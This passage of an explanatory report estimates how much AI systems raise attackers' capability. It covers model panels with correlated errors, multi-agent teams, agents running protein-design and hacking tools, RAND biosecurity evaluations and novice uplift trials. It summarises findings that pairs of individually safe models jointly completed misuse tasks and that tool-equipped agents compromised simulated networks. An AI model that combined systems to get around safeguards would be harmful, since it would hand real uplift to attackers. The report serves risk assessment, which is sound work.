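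### How far to trust the numbers

Multiplying the estimates for many steps magnifies small errors. If experts overestimate each of ten steps by 10%, the total is 2.6 times too high. Wide ranges show some of this uncertainty but cannot correct an error that most experts share.

SaferAI also used two benchmarks to represent every skill an attacker might use. The largest uplift was for fraudulent emails, which depend on persuasion, a skill neither benchmark tests. For ransom negotiations, SaferAI resorted to Cybench because its cryptography puzzles give some indication of how well attackers could encrypt a victim's files. Some of the human experts objected that the benchmark task they were shown had little to do with the step they had to estimate.

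A critic commenting on SaferAI's account thought experts should simply estimate the yearly damage, because multiplying separate factors leaves out the fact that profitable attacks attract more attackers and heavy losses push defenders to improve. SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that those who give only an overall figure may be imagining different attacks. An overall figure would also not show where the risk comes from. SaferAI conceded that the static structure is probably its method's biggest drawback for now, and hopes to use direct estimates to check the detailed ones. Its defence supports using the method to compare the steps of an attack more than to predict total damage.

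SaferAI has not yet compared the models with real incidents, and advises against using the figures directly for decisions without further validation. Jackson and colleagues, who include several SaferAI staff, see no quick remedy, because ten parameters form 45 pairs that might be correlated, and a model that included every dependence could need more guesses than the original. They also warn that asking language models to estimate the risks of language models could be circular.

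The baseline is also getting harder to measure, because records of attacks without AI will become scarce as attackers build it into their ordinary work. Jackson and colleagues think that researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and run trials to estimate uplift.

### Similar models in biology

SaferAI is now applying its method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Others have already published similarly structured work on biology. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a score for a standalone model's written answers. The method splits an answer into steps, predicts each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar examples in a reference set, and multiplies these probabilities. The score estimates how often the instructions would work if someone followed them exactly. It doesn't account for whether a novice could follow them or whether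 a second tool would catch the mistakes.

The research organisation GovAI also wants to turn test scores into estimates of risk. Its paper *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives the author's 5th, 50th and 95th percentile estimates beside the reviewers' median answers, so readers can see how far the author and reviewers disagree. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, call for benchmarks based on a breakdown of the task into its key elements. Such benchmarks would make it easier to see which steps a model does not help with, and therefore which other tools would complement it.

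### Attackers with several AI systems

SaferAI's cyber models already combine tools to a small extent. For the late-2025 level, SaferAI used the Cybench score from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the BountyBench score from OpenAI's Codex, so the imagined attacker has one company's system for some steps and the other's for the rest. The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are in effect combined uplift for an attacker who always has the stronger system available.

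SaferAI suggests that an analyst could also represent the use of several models by entering a spread of benchmark scores instead of a single one. This works for a population where some attackers have a strong system and others a weak one, but it can understate what one attacker gains by switching between systems. Suppose that system A gives a 0.9 chance of success on the first of two steps and 0.5 on the second, while system B gives the reverse. An attacker who uses only one of the systems completes both steps 45% of the time, whichever system it is, and averaging those two results also gives 45%. An attacker who uses A for the first step and B for the second succeeds 81% of the time.

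An OR node is the natural choice for two systems that attempt the same step, but its formula is correct only if the systems fail independently.

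## Several models working on the same task

Two models that attempt the same step seldom fail independently, which limits what the second one adds. Someone who has asked one chat model to check a footbridge joint might still gain from asking another. The second model may be better at this kind of calculation, catch a mistake in the first answer, or happen to succeed simply because it is another try.

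### What an independent opinion is worth

Suppose three models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and the builder uses the majority answer. If their mistakes are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³) and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. If the three models always give identical answers, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as one model. If they give identical answers on half the questions and answer independently on the rest, the majority is right 74.2% of the time.

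Voting can also reduce accuracy, even when the models' errors are fully independent. Three models that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time. If one model is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the majority is right 79.2% of the time, so the builder would do better to use the strongest model alone.

People need a vote only when they cannot recognise a correct answer. If a structural program can reliably test each design, the builder needs only one of the three models to be right. If each model is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, at least one is right 97.3% of the time, which is nearly 19 percentage points more often than the vote is right.

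For scores, as when a panel of AI judges grades an essay, the equivalent calculation uses the variance, a measure of how widely errors spread. Let each of n judges have errors with variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two judges' errors. Then:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] ÷ n

The formula comes from adding up the judges' errors. The variance of the sum has n terms of σ² and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², and averaging divides the total by n². With ρ = 0, the variance of the average is σ²/n, which shrinks as judges are added. With ρ = 1, it stays at σ². For values of ρ in between, it stays above ρσ² however many judges there are.

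Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent judges who would be equally reliable, n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]. This number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation between judges | 3 judges are worth | 9 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

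The formula leaves out any error that is the same on every question. If all the judges score five marks too high, their average is also five marks too high.

### How alike the mistakes are

Models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one dataset, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Random guessing among the three wrong options would produce agreement a third of the time, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with an expected 13%.

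Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often on answers marked wrong, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Some of that agreement may come from errors in the answer key, since accurate models that gave the true answer to a mislabelled question would all be marked wrong. If the pattern is real, a second model's answer adds less independent information as models improve.

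Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel of models. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The majority was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. In a simulation of independent judges with the same individual error patterns, the majority was right on about 94%. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of this gap. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

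Kohli counted a judge as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, and deliberately chose many items on which the annotators disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings. But other panels gave similar results. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that differences in model family, prompt style or training did not remove the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping, 21 combinations of model and prompt were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so using models from different companies helped more than varying the prompt. The panel still outperformed each of its members.

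Correlations between pairs also don't show how often all the models in a group fail together. For example, suppose three models answer four equally common kinds of question. All three are wrong on one kind, and only one model is wrong on each of the other kinds, a different one each time. Each model is then wrong on 50% of questions and each pair is wrong together on 25%, as they would be if their errors were independent. But all three are wrong together on 25% of questions, twice the 12.5% expected with independent errors.

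In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) measured this joint failure in 67 models from 21 providers. Every model failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of choosing among their answers could score above 94.8%. The best single model scored 83.6%, so a perfect method would gain 11 points. With only 17 joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

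Chen asked models 79 graduate-level science questions, first with multiple-choice options and then without. At least one model got each question right with the options, but there were ten that no model got right without them. Lucky guesses probably explain much of the difference, since a large group of models choosing among a few options will usually include one that picks the right answer. The steps of a real project rarely come with options, so multiple-choice tests may overstate how well several models make up for one another's errors.

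### Mixing models from different companies

Even when one of the models has the right answer, the user has to know which one. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4% on 615 business questions. A user who picked the best answer to each question from among that model, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview would have scored 92.8%, but would have needed to know already which answer was best.

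Chen tried to capture this kind of gain with software that reads each question and picks a model to answer it. With 15 models and a mix of fairly easy tests, the best version captured about 9% of the possible gain, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Another version, a language model given a description of each model's strengths, chose the same model every time. The wording of a question is apparently little help in predicting which model will answer it correctly.

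Voting did worse than using one good model. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from the 15 models. On average, the majority vote scored 10 percentage points below the trio's best member on the harder test and 2 points below on the easier mixture. Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, found much the same with 23 open models on difficult science questions. Whether the system picked a model in advance, took a vote or had an AI judge choose among the answers, adding models nearly always left it further below its best member. Groups of models from a single family did best, though most of them still scored below their best member.

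Marjanović and colleagues also found that a general model with 8 billion parameters outperformed versions that developers had specialised for physics and chemistry, including on questions in those subjects. A label such as "chemistry model" is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a different strength, and a person who adds a specialised language model to a general one may gain nothing from its specialism.

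*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion. Yang, Qu and colleagues report that two diverse agents can match or exceed 16 identical ones. Diversity here includes different personas as well as different models. In one comparison on school mathematics, eight agents with varied personas scored 93.7% by voting, while 16 with the same persona scored 89.7%.

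The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Yang and colleagues compared their mixture of three models with the average of the separate models, and a mixture can score above that average and still score below its best model. Their models were also small and similar in size, so weak models were less likely to outvote a strong one. Under similar conditions, with six models of roughly equal accuracy, Chen found that a vote of three different models scored about 2.7 percentage points higher than a vote of three answers from the best one. The gain was positive in all 60 splits of the data, but on mathematics it was smaller and not statistically significant.

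Choosing models that make different mistakes adds little once they are chosen for accuracy. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) describes a method for finding accurate models whose mistakes differ. Across seven multiple-choice benchmarks, teams of three chosen this way from 11 small models scored 75.5%, compared with 74.7% for teams chosen on accuracy alone and about 72% for random teams.

When someone asks every model the same question, the best single model provides most of the available gain, so the "better tool only" rule gives a reasonable first estimate. The main exception is someone who can test the answers. A volunteer in a biology trial who compares two models' replies but can't judge them is in a situation closer to the voting experiments than to that of a perfect chooser, who always picks the best answer.

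### Using one model to check another

A second model can also help by rejecting bad answers. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a checker accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker accepts 54 correct ones and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of accepted answers are correct. If the user keeps asking until the checker accepts an answer, accuracy could rise by up to 22 percentage points. A checker that accepted 90% of both correct and wrong answers would not improve accuracy.

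Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, used this measure to study 37 open models on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from checking their own answers, more from checking those of other models in the same family, and most from checking those of models in other families. The more similar the two models' answers were, the less the check helped. Stronger models were more useful as checkers for other families but no better at improving their own work, perhaps because they already check themselves while answering. Checking helped more on mathematical and logical tasks than on factual questions.

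This is better evidence for using two companies' models than the voting studies provide. A weaker model can override a stronger one on any question in a vote, whereas a checker can only accept or reject an answer, so its differences from the first model help more. But Lu and colleagues used models of up to 72 billion parameters on problems with known solutions, and a checker may be less reliable on problems without them.

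Agents that share a task can also spoil each other's work. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, released in November 2026, covers 19 models, including Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1. The study scores each model only on tasks it can complete alone, which separates teamwork from general ability. Scores fell by 20 to 47 points once a teammate created a problem, a loss that testing the models separately would miss. Gemini 4 Argon had the best result, 82.2 at its high-effort setting.

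### Work that splits up and work that must go in order

So far, each model has attempted the whole task. A team of agents can instead divide it, and the results then depend heavily on the task's structure. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025; not the Kim who studied correlated errors), from a group at Google and MIT, is the broadest comparison. It compared single agents with four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents debating as equals, agents under a coordinator, and a mixture of the last two. The experiment covered six benchmarks and 260 configurations, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

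Teams did best on financial analysis, where one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. A single agent scored 34.9% on average, and a team with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%.

Teams did worst at planning in the game Minecraft, where each action changes which actions are possible next. Single agents scored 56.8%, while the best kind of team scored 34.6% and the worst scored 17.0%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, even though the recipe was quick to find and every agent could already see the inventory. Messages between the agents used up effort that the task needed.

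| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | About 55% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | About 21% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Minecraft planning | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Across all six benchmarks, the average effect of a team was almost exactly zero. Teams tended to lower performance on tasks where a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is approximate, since OpenAI's models scored 46.5% working alone on the finance task but 79% with a coordinator. A single agent also scored above the threshold on Minecraft planning, so the need to do steps in order may not fully explain why teams did worse there.

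The experiment gave teams and single agents equal computing budgets, so each team member had less to work with. That makes the comparison fair, but a well-funded attacker could give every agent a full budget and lose less performance by using a team. The study also compared team structures one model at a time, so it doesn't show whether a team of models from several companies would do better.

When a study does not hold computing effort equal, a gain from extra computing can be mistaken for a gain from teamwork. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared six systems that design agent teams automatically with one model that answered five times and took the majority answer. The single model usually matched or beat the teams, some of which cost ten times as much. The main exception was very hard mathematics with the two strongest models. Teams can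 still help if the work is divided sensibly. The researchers built a financial puzzle with separable parts and designed a team for it by hand. That team outperformed the automatically designed ones, and with most models it also offered better value than the repeated answers.

Sharing findings during a task can improve results more than adding agents. *AgentFugue* (Hu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 questions that required long web searches. One agent running DeepSeek-v4-Flash scored 56.2%. Two copies scored 59.0% when a planner directed them and merged their results at the end, a difference small enough to be chance. Two copies that could read notes on each other's discoveries and dead ends scored 71.2%. Both copies used the same model, so the gain did not come from combining the strengths of different companies' models. However, the pair had twice one agent's search budget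 and needed a separate model that the researchers had trained to write and retrieve the notes.

A harmful project would probably involve searching for information, which is easy to split among agents, and carrying out procedures that are hard to split because each step depends on the last. If those procedures are the bottleneck, a team of agents that searches better will raise the chance of completing the project by only a few percentage points.

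### A pair that far outperformed its members

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025) reports a misuse test in which two models together succeeded in about 43% of cases, while neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%.

The pair's 43% success rate shows a strong complement effect. Adding the two models' separate rates predicts at most 6%, so the pair exceeded the additive prediction by at least 37 percentage points. The result also passes VanderWeele and Knol's stricter test, because 43% is more than the sum of the separate rates with nothing subtracted. If all three conditions used the same cases, at least 37% of those cases succeeded with the pair and failed with each model alone. Shared mistakes limit a vote because its members all try to supply the same thing, but they are much less limiting when each model supplies something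 the other lacks.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The models date from 2024, and a current model might succeed more often alone, leaving less for a partner to add, or it might be a better partner. The dataset was synthetic, so its cases may be tidier than real ones. An AI model graded the results, and Kim, Garg and colleagues found that AI judges tend to overrate models less accurate than themselves because they accept mistakes they would also make. A lenient grader could have raised all three success rates, but it could create most of a gap this wide only by favouring the pair's work.

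Other pairs gained less, so 43% is not typical. It is also not the chance that an attack would succeed, because the test measured whether models completed set tasks, and an attacker would still have to carry out the rest of the project.

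## Agents that operate specialised software

A language model and a specialised program rarely make the same mistakes, because they do different kinds of work. An agent that runs the footbridge builder's structural program takes the place of a trained operator, and the program does calculations that the model cannot do reliably. An agent can also carry out physical actions through software that controls a machine.

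Agents that operate biological software help novices and experts in different ways. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, notes that users of advanced biological software often have to choose the right program, prepare its inputs, write scripts and interpret technical results. An agent that does these tasks helps novices most. People who can already run the software gain more from an agent that coordinates several programs and improves their designs, which the brief treats as a separate risk.

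### With and without the tools

Measuring an interaction requires four success rates. The rate for the program alone is the hardest to define, because the program does nothing until someone runs it. An expert, a novice with the manual, or a fixed script could run it, and each choice gives a different baseline. For example, the same agent might add nothing to an expert's results but account for nearly all of a novice's.

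*VibeProteinBench* (Seo, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with and without tools, and some specialised programs on their own, on harmless protein-design tasks. The models had to answer questions about a protein's properties, improve an existing protein, and design a new one for a stated purpose. Other software scored the designs, so the pass rates below are predictions that laboratory tests might not confirm.

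| Model | Questions, without → with tools | Modifications, without → with tools | New designs, without → with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 82.6% → 84.7% | 56.7% → 60.0% | 7.6% → 12.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.0% → 82.3% | 38.3% → 45.0% | 14.8% → 20.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.8% → 84.8% | 40.0% → 55.0% | 11.4% → 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.7% → 74.0% | 40.0% → 56.7% | 5.7% → 12.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.1% → 76.2% | 45.0% → 65.0% | 5.7% → 6.2% |

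Tools raised all 15 scores, by 0.5 to 26.3 percentage points. The average gain was about 9 points on the questions, 12 on the modifications and 6 on the new designs. Even with tools, the best agent failed at 76% of the new designs.

The agents also failed in new ways when they had tools. Without tools, 99.5% of Qwen3.5's answers to the design tasks were at least valid protein sequences, but with them only 63.3% were. That probably explains why its pass rate on those tasks barely changed. An AI model that reviewed the agents' logs found that in 55.4% of runs the agent submitted a protein without checking its structure.

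Two programs built to design proteins that attach to a chosen target outscored all the language models on that type of task. But three other programs, which turn short descriptions into proteins, solved none of the tasks that called for modifying an existing protein, because they designed a new one each time. A language model may therefore help mainly by working out what the user wants. Someone who needs only one standard type of design and can run the right program may gain little from adding a model.

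In the modification tasks, experts had already specified which parts of the protein to change and which to leave alone. When Seo and colleagues removed this guidance, four of the five agents did worse, and Qwen3.5 fell from 65.0% to 38.3%. The scoring was also more lenient without the guidance, so the true loss may be larger. These agents were better at running the software than at deciding what to do with it.

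### Agents, scripts and experts

*Benchmarking and behavioral characterization of LLM agents for protein design* (Kim and Romero, 2026) compares AI agents with a fixed script on BioDesignBench, a benchmark with 76 protein-design tasks and 17 tools, marked out of 100. According to Romero Lab's *BioDesignBench* leaderboard, the script scored 54.2 and a human expert 61.2. The best agent, running DeepSeek V3, scored 60.4, about 6 marks more than the script. Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without guidance, did much worse than the script and scored zero on 75 of the 76 tasks. The leaderboard has no scores for models without tools, so it doesn't show how much the software adds to a model's performance.

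The agents produced candidate designs about as fast as the expert but ran the checking tools only about 14% as intensively. Kim and Romero therefore reran 18 tasks and made two of the agents check each candidate in at least three different ways. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 58.7 to 68.1 and GPT-5's from 46.8 to 62.7. Kim and Romero conclude that the weakness comes from how the agents behave rather than from a basic limit on their ability.

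Extra checking made the agents work more like experts, but there is no sign that it made their designs better. The marking scheme gives up to 35 marks for choosing suitable tools and organising the work, and up to 35 for the predicted quality of the designs. Nearly all of GPT-5's gain came from tool choice and organisation, while its quality marks fell from 15.4 to 15.0. DeepSeek V3's quality marks stayed at 16.1. In a control run, the agents did a similar amount of extra computing with a narrower range of checks. GPT-5 still gained 14.7 marks, so the variety of checks hardly mattered for that model.

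These models date from 2025, and newer ones do better. Adaptyv, a company that makes and tests proteins in an automated laboratory, reports that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 matched or exceeded human experts on many protein-design tasks. However, Anthropic reports that when Claude ran design campaigns by itself, it worked from a single set of instructions about 16,000 words long. Whoever wrote them may have supplied much of the know-how, and a novice would not have such a document.

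### RAND's two biosecurity evaluations

RAND, an American research organisation, published two evaluations in 2026 of how far agents can take over the operator's job in work that someone could misuse. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents running models such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The agents first had to name a suitable program for a stated function. Six of the seven scored above 80% when they chose from a list of 53.

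On questions that described a fuller research scenario, many scores fell to about 30–70%. Refusals and content filters caused some of the drop, since RAND counted them as failures, but models that answered nearly everything also did worse. The researchers wrote the two sets of questions separately, so the scenario questions may have been harder.

The agents then had to operate two programs, one that makes predictions about proteins and one that redesigns them. They had ten attempts at each version of a task, with the software already installed. Many of the agents that attempted the prediction task succeeded often, though not every time. Failures were frequently caused by a single mistake, such as a calculation error or incomplete input data. Grok 4.3 often abandoned the redesign task because it wrongly assumed the computer was too weak to run the program.

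Lee and colleagues also varied the amount of biological detail in the prompt to imitate users with more or less knowledge. More detail helped the agents on the simpler redesign task but made them do worse on the harder one. Refusals by the strongest models make that pattern less certain. If it holds, a user's knowledge of biology does not necessarily improve an agent's results, because the agent may fail at something that the extra knowledge does not address.

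The study gives no uplift figure. It had no human participants and no agents working without the programs, and it tested one program at a time, whereas real design work usually needs several. The researchers also did not check whether the redesigned proteins would function. They think that a person who stayed involved could correct many of the agents' individual mistakes, so testing agents alone may understate the risk. They leave open whether an agent that can handle one program could manage a series of them.

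RAND's *Bridging the Digital to Physical Divide* (2026) covers a later step, turning a digital design into physical material. Eight models used a simulated interface to a laboratory machine, and all of them produced coherent designs in some attempts. *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), a summary of the evaluation, reports that models released before GPT-5 consistently overlooked one small but essential requirement. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro met it and reliably passed every criterion, including expert review. Researchers also made one agent's design for a harmless fluorescent protein in a real laboratory. The design worked, with only minor changes to the agent's written procedure.

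That one requirement was a bottleneck for the older models. Help meeting it would have made a large difference to someone using an older model but almost none to someone using a newer one, so that help and a better model are substitutes. The evaluation did not test models combined with such help, or people working with agents, and it covered only one way of preparing the material.

Refusals limit what both evaluations can show about the models' abilities. In the second, four of the eight models refused every request about the more sensitive of the two test materials. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026), a separate benchmark of protein-design software, found that seven of 15 models refused every task. A zero from one of these models measures its safeguards under the test's conditions, not its ability to use the software.

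### Toolkits and test networks in cybersecurity

The clearest comparison that keeps the model the same comes from cybersecurity. In 2025 Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University tested six language models on ten simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers, with and without a toolkit that turns a model's general plans into specific commands. Without the toolkit, no model completed an attack on any network, and the most any model did was steal a single file. With it, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four more.

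The toolkit does nothing without a model to direct it, just as the Finnish manual was no use without the translator. Testing the models alone would have shown almost no danger. However, the researchers had built parts of the toolkit with these networks in mind, and the networks had no active defences, so five out of ten is a poor guide to what the same pairing would achieve on other networks.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests agents on simulated networks, but it varies the model and the computing budget more than the tools. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two such networks, a corporate one that takes 32 steps to complete and an industrial one that takes seven. Across seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each doubling of the computing budget brought roughly the same extra progress, with no sign of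 levelling off.

In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave results for newer models. A late version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the corporate network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. It was the first model to complete both. GPT-5.5 completed the corporate network in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could be due to chance.

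By the product rule, an agent that completes all 32 steps three times in ten has an average success rate of about 96.3% per step. Halving the failures at each step would raise the completion rate from 30% to about 55%. Software that makes an agent slightly more reliable at each step could therefore make it much more likely to finish a long chain. AISI acknowledges that the simple software around its agents lowers their scores on its shorter tests, but does not estimate by how much. The agents also started with access to AISI's networks, which had no active defences.

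### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a two-year competition for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The seven finalists in 2025 combined language models with conventional program analysis, the automated testing that security engineers have used for years. Together they found 77% of the planted flaws, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025). The models, systems and rules all changed between the two rounds, so the improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them.

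Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *SoK*, their study of the final. They ran conventional testing alone on the 63 planted flaws they analysed. The table divides these flaws by programming language.

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by conventional testing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
| Missed by conventional testing, found by a finalist | 8 | 14 | 22 |
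| Missed by both | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The finalists found 22 of the 29 flaws that conventional testing missed. Zhang, Park and colleagues credit the language models for these additional finds, because nearly all the teams already used conventional testing and few had improved it in other ways. Most of the additional finds were in Java, where conventional testing did badly, so the two methods largely made up for each other's weaknesses.

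The comparison overstates how well both sides performed. Conventional testing ran in laboratory conditions and only on parts of the software known to contain flaws, while the 22 extra finds combine the results of seven separate systems. The study also has no results for finding flaws with language models alone. One team that used language models only in supporting roles still earned the second-highest score for finding flaws, which suggests that much of the ability to find flaws came from the older software.

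A second agent may add few repairs when it uses the same model as the first. The researchers gave two simple coding agents, both running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, proof of each flaw and asked for a fix. One repaired 31 flaws and the other 33, but together they repaired only 36. If their failures had been independent, the total would have been about 48. Automatic tests were also an unreliable way to choose among the fixes. Human reviewers rejected 38% of one agent's fixes and 46% of the other's after those fixes had passed every automatic test.

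Combining many programs also creates more places for something to break. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, against 219.4 for the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running after the next two teams' systems had stopped. Another system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw and then crashed. Zhang, Park and colleagues estimate that a system that used only the basic methods, but applied them reliably, would have finished in the top three. An attacker who assembled a similar collection of tools would face the same engineering problem, and testing each tool separately in a laboratory would not reveal it.

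DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending in the final at $359,000, of which $82,000 went to language models and most of the rest to ordinary computing. Each successful task cost about $152.

### Whether stronger models still need the tools

A stronger model can do more without tools, which makes them less valuable, but it can also use them better, which makes them more valuable, and either effect could be larger. In January 2026, Anthropic returned to its simulated networks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the passage quoted in Security Boulevard's *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (2026), the newer model succeeded on a minority of the networks with only standard, open-source tools. It no longer needed the custom toolkit on those networks, but the passage gives no results for Sonnet 4.5 with the toolkit, so how much the toolkit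 would help on the rest is unknown.

The protein-design results are mixed on whether stronger models gain less from tools. GPT-5.4 had the highest unaided scores on questions and modifications, and gained the least from tools on both. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained more than its predecessor, V3.2, on questions (11.0 points against 3.3) and new designs (12.4 against 6.7), and only slightly less on modifications. GPT-5.4's small gain on questions may also reflect a ceiling, since no agent scored above 85%.

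The tool's function probably matters more than the model's general strength. A better model can learn to translate plans into commands without a toolkit. A tool that runs heavy calculations is harder to replace, and no model can replace a machine that makes physical material.

Good interfaces still help the agents of late 2026. Butcher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Efficient Agentic Protein Design with Toolset Harnessing*, gave agents a common interface to more than 50 protein-design programs. Across nine tasks, these agents processed 86% less text and spent 64% less on specialised computing than agents without the interface, and more of their designs passed. At that rate, a fixed computing budget would pay for nearly three times as many attempts, so an interface with these savings could raise the chance of eventual success even if it didn't improve individual attempts. In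 robotics, Anthropic likewise found that a model's score depends as much on the robot's body and the control interface as on the model.

None of these experiments gives all four success rates for a harmful task with a current model. Anthropic's toolkit study comes closest, but its models are now old, and its follow-up did not test the new model with the toolkit. RAND's evaluations used stronger models but always gave them the software. The agents worked alone in all the tests, so the results cannot show how much a novice would gain from using an agent, or whether the novice would notice when the agent had submitted an unchecked design.

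## Biology trials in which people had several models

When people use the models themselves, the gain depends heavily on the task. In February 2026, two research groups published trials in which novices could switch freely between models from several companies. In one, novices answered biology questions and wrote code, and those with models did far better than those with only the internet. In the other, novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory, and the models made no measurable difference to how many finished the whole project.

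### Questions and coding tasks

Zhang and colleagues, whose odds ratio of 4.16 comes from the first of these trials, recruited 57 novices in two cohorts. Ten people, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English, psychology and film, spent two months on six sets of written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without models so the researchers could compare each person's results. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python. Most did a single coding task, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use models.

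Time limits ran from 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest coding task. When participants had models, they used one interface that offered Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several others. Once an hour they could also run Gemini Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes a report. They used the agent on 37.5% of tasks.

Novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. Dashes in the table mark scores the paper does not give as numbers.

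| Benchmark | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Standalone models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% (best) |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2% | – | 60.5% (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8% | – | 21.1% (best) |
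| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one of three tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | – | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – | – |

The eighth benchmark, World Class Biology, also showed a gain. On the Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, models helped with two of the three coding tasks, and nobody in either group scored any points on the third.

Three of the tests used questions with several correct options, and a person had to mark all of them to score. Random guessing would get a question with four options right about one time in 16, and a question with more options less often. The internet group's 5.1% on the Virology Capabilities Test was therefore close to what guessing would produce. All-or-nothing scoring can create an artificial threshold, but Zhang and colleagues also counted how many selections each person got wrong. People with models did better on that measure too, at every checkpoint.

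The averages for the six written benchmarks all come from the same ten people. Their answers to hundreds of questions can give a fairly precise estimate of how much the models helped them, but a much rougher estimate of how much the models would help other people.

Novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. Some of the novices' lead may come from extra time, since they had up to 90 minutes on the multiple-choice tests while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. Nobody tested experts with models, so the trial can't show whether the models narrowed the gap between novices and experts or would have raised both groups' scores.

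Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, for reasons covered in the next section. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. That benchmark had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is equivalent to five correct answers. A few participants had also found some of the questions online, and the researchers stopped collecting data for this benchmark early.

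### The task on which models did not help

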